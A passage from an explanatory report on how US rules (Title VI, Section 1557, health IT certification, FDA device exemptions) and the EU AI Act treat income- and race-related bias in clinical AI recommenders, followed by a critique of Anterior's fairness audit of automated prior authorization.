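A second law has become less useful against unintended bias. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS rules had also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. In July 2026, HHS ended this "disparate-impact" liability, arguing that it went beyond the statute and encouraged organizations to make decisions by race. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

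Suppose a hospital's software recommends a weaker drug to Medicaid patients, who are more often Black than the hospital's other patients. Under the old Title VI rules, HHS could have investigated the racial gap whatever its cause. Now it would need evidence of intent, which is hard to find when a model learned the pattern from old prescriptions. Patients can't bring a disparate-impact claim themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue on that basis under Title VI. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* stresses that the change is limited to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how HHS would now treat an unintended racial gap under Section 1557.

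### Health record certification and the FDA

The US rule that deals most directly with social determinants is about to lose its provisions on them. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. These include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and whether its inputs include race, language or social determinants data. A hospital could therefore learn that a recommender used housing data without testing the recommender itself.

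ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal office for health information technology, was published on October 28. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that it is milder than the version the office proposed in December 2025. The final rule removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria, while the proposal would have removed 34, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). However, the final rule still removes the AI disclosure requirement and a duty to manage the tools' risks, effective December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic.

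The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients and that the paperwork discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. This objection is persuasive, since a description of training data is useful to a purchasing committee even if a doctor treating a patient has little use for it. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts, though a small clinic may have little bargaining power.

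The office also argued that responsibility for safe algorithms lies with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, and a 2016 law exempts much decision support software. To be exempt, a tool must support a health professional's decision, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, and not analyze medical images or signals. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency applies these conditions. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients isn't exempt under this law.

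The independent review condition could matter for leakage, because a doctor can't properly review the basis for an LLM's recommendation if the patient's zip code changed it and the explanation omits this. Still, the FDA mainly considers whether a device is safe and effective for its intended patients, and the exemption doesn't require anyone to compare recommendations for rich and poor patients. For an exempt tool, the main remaining federal protection is Section 1557, which doesn't cover income or housing.

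### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers social circumstances more broadly, but its main duties for medical software don't apply yet. Software that recommends drugs will often count as a medical device in the EU, and a device that needs an outside assessment is "high-risk" under the Act. Its developer will have to check the training data for biases likely to harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.

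The first of these grounds doesn't depend on a list of protected traits. If software learned from a dataset to recommend less effective drugs for poor patients, the bias could harm their health whatever their race. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination based on "social origin" and "property". The developer's duty therefore seems to cover bias related to income and housing, although no court has ruled on a case like this.

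In July 2026, an amendment postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, so it is the relevant one for most drug recommenders.

| Rule | Who has the main duty | Income and housing | Position in early December 2026 |
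|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 | Providers and insurers that receive federal money | Not protected | In force |
| US certification rules | Developers of certified record software | Developers must disclose use of social data | Disclosure duty ends December 28 |
| FDA device rules | Developers of software that counts as a device | No specific duty | Many tools exempt |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Probably covered | Postponed, to August 2028 for medical devices |

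### An audit of automated prior authorization

A company can compare its software's performance for richer and poorer patients even when no law requires it. Anterior, a US company, did so for software that handles prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before paying for a treatment. The software reads a patient's records and the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approving the request or sending it to a person for further review, but never denying it.

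In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), company staff Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane describe their audit of the software. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases covering 27 guidelines, and counted every disagreement as an error by the software. They chose not to compare approval rates because groups with different illnesses may qualify for treatment at different rates. They decided in advance to accept differences in error rates of less than 5 percentage points.

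| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points |
| Non-White and White | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 points |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 points |

The records didn't contain income, so the researchers used insurance as a proxy. They classed Medicaid and individually purchased Affordable Care Act marketplace plans as lower status, and employer and other commercial plans as higher. They excluded Medicare patients because Medicare coverage is a poor indicator of income.

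Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that the software performed equally well across sex, age and socioeconomic status, but that the results for race were inconclusive. They were right to be cautious about race, because that comparison had only about a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and its confidence intervals extended beyond 5 points after adjustment for the guideline and other characteristics.

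The limit of 5 percentage points is generous for software with an error rate of about 6%. If the rate were 5.7% for richer patients and 10.6% for poorer ones, the difference would be within the limit, although poorer patients would face nearly twice as many errors. The actual result is better, but the confidence interval is still compatible with a rate of 8.5% for poorer patients.

Counting all errors together can also hide unequal treatment, because a wrong approval gives the patient the treatment sooner, while an unnecessary review delays it. If the software made errors in 6% of cases for both groups, the audit would find no difference, even if all the errors for richer patients were wrong approvals and all those for poorer patients were unnecessary reviews. The researchers classified each error by type, so they could check for this by reporting the two rates separately.

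Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the audit would treat any bias in the nurses' decisions as correct. The adjusted analysis also compares patients under the same guideline, which helps find errors in how the software applies it but can't show whether insurers use stricter guidelines for poorer patients.

A hospital could adapt Anterior's audit to a drug recommender if it replaced the nurses' decisions with a blind clinical review and reported undertreatment and overtreatment separately. It could also set a smaller acceptable difference for drugs with serious risks. It would still need a counterfactual test, which Anterior's audit didn't include.
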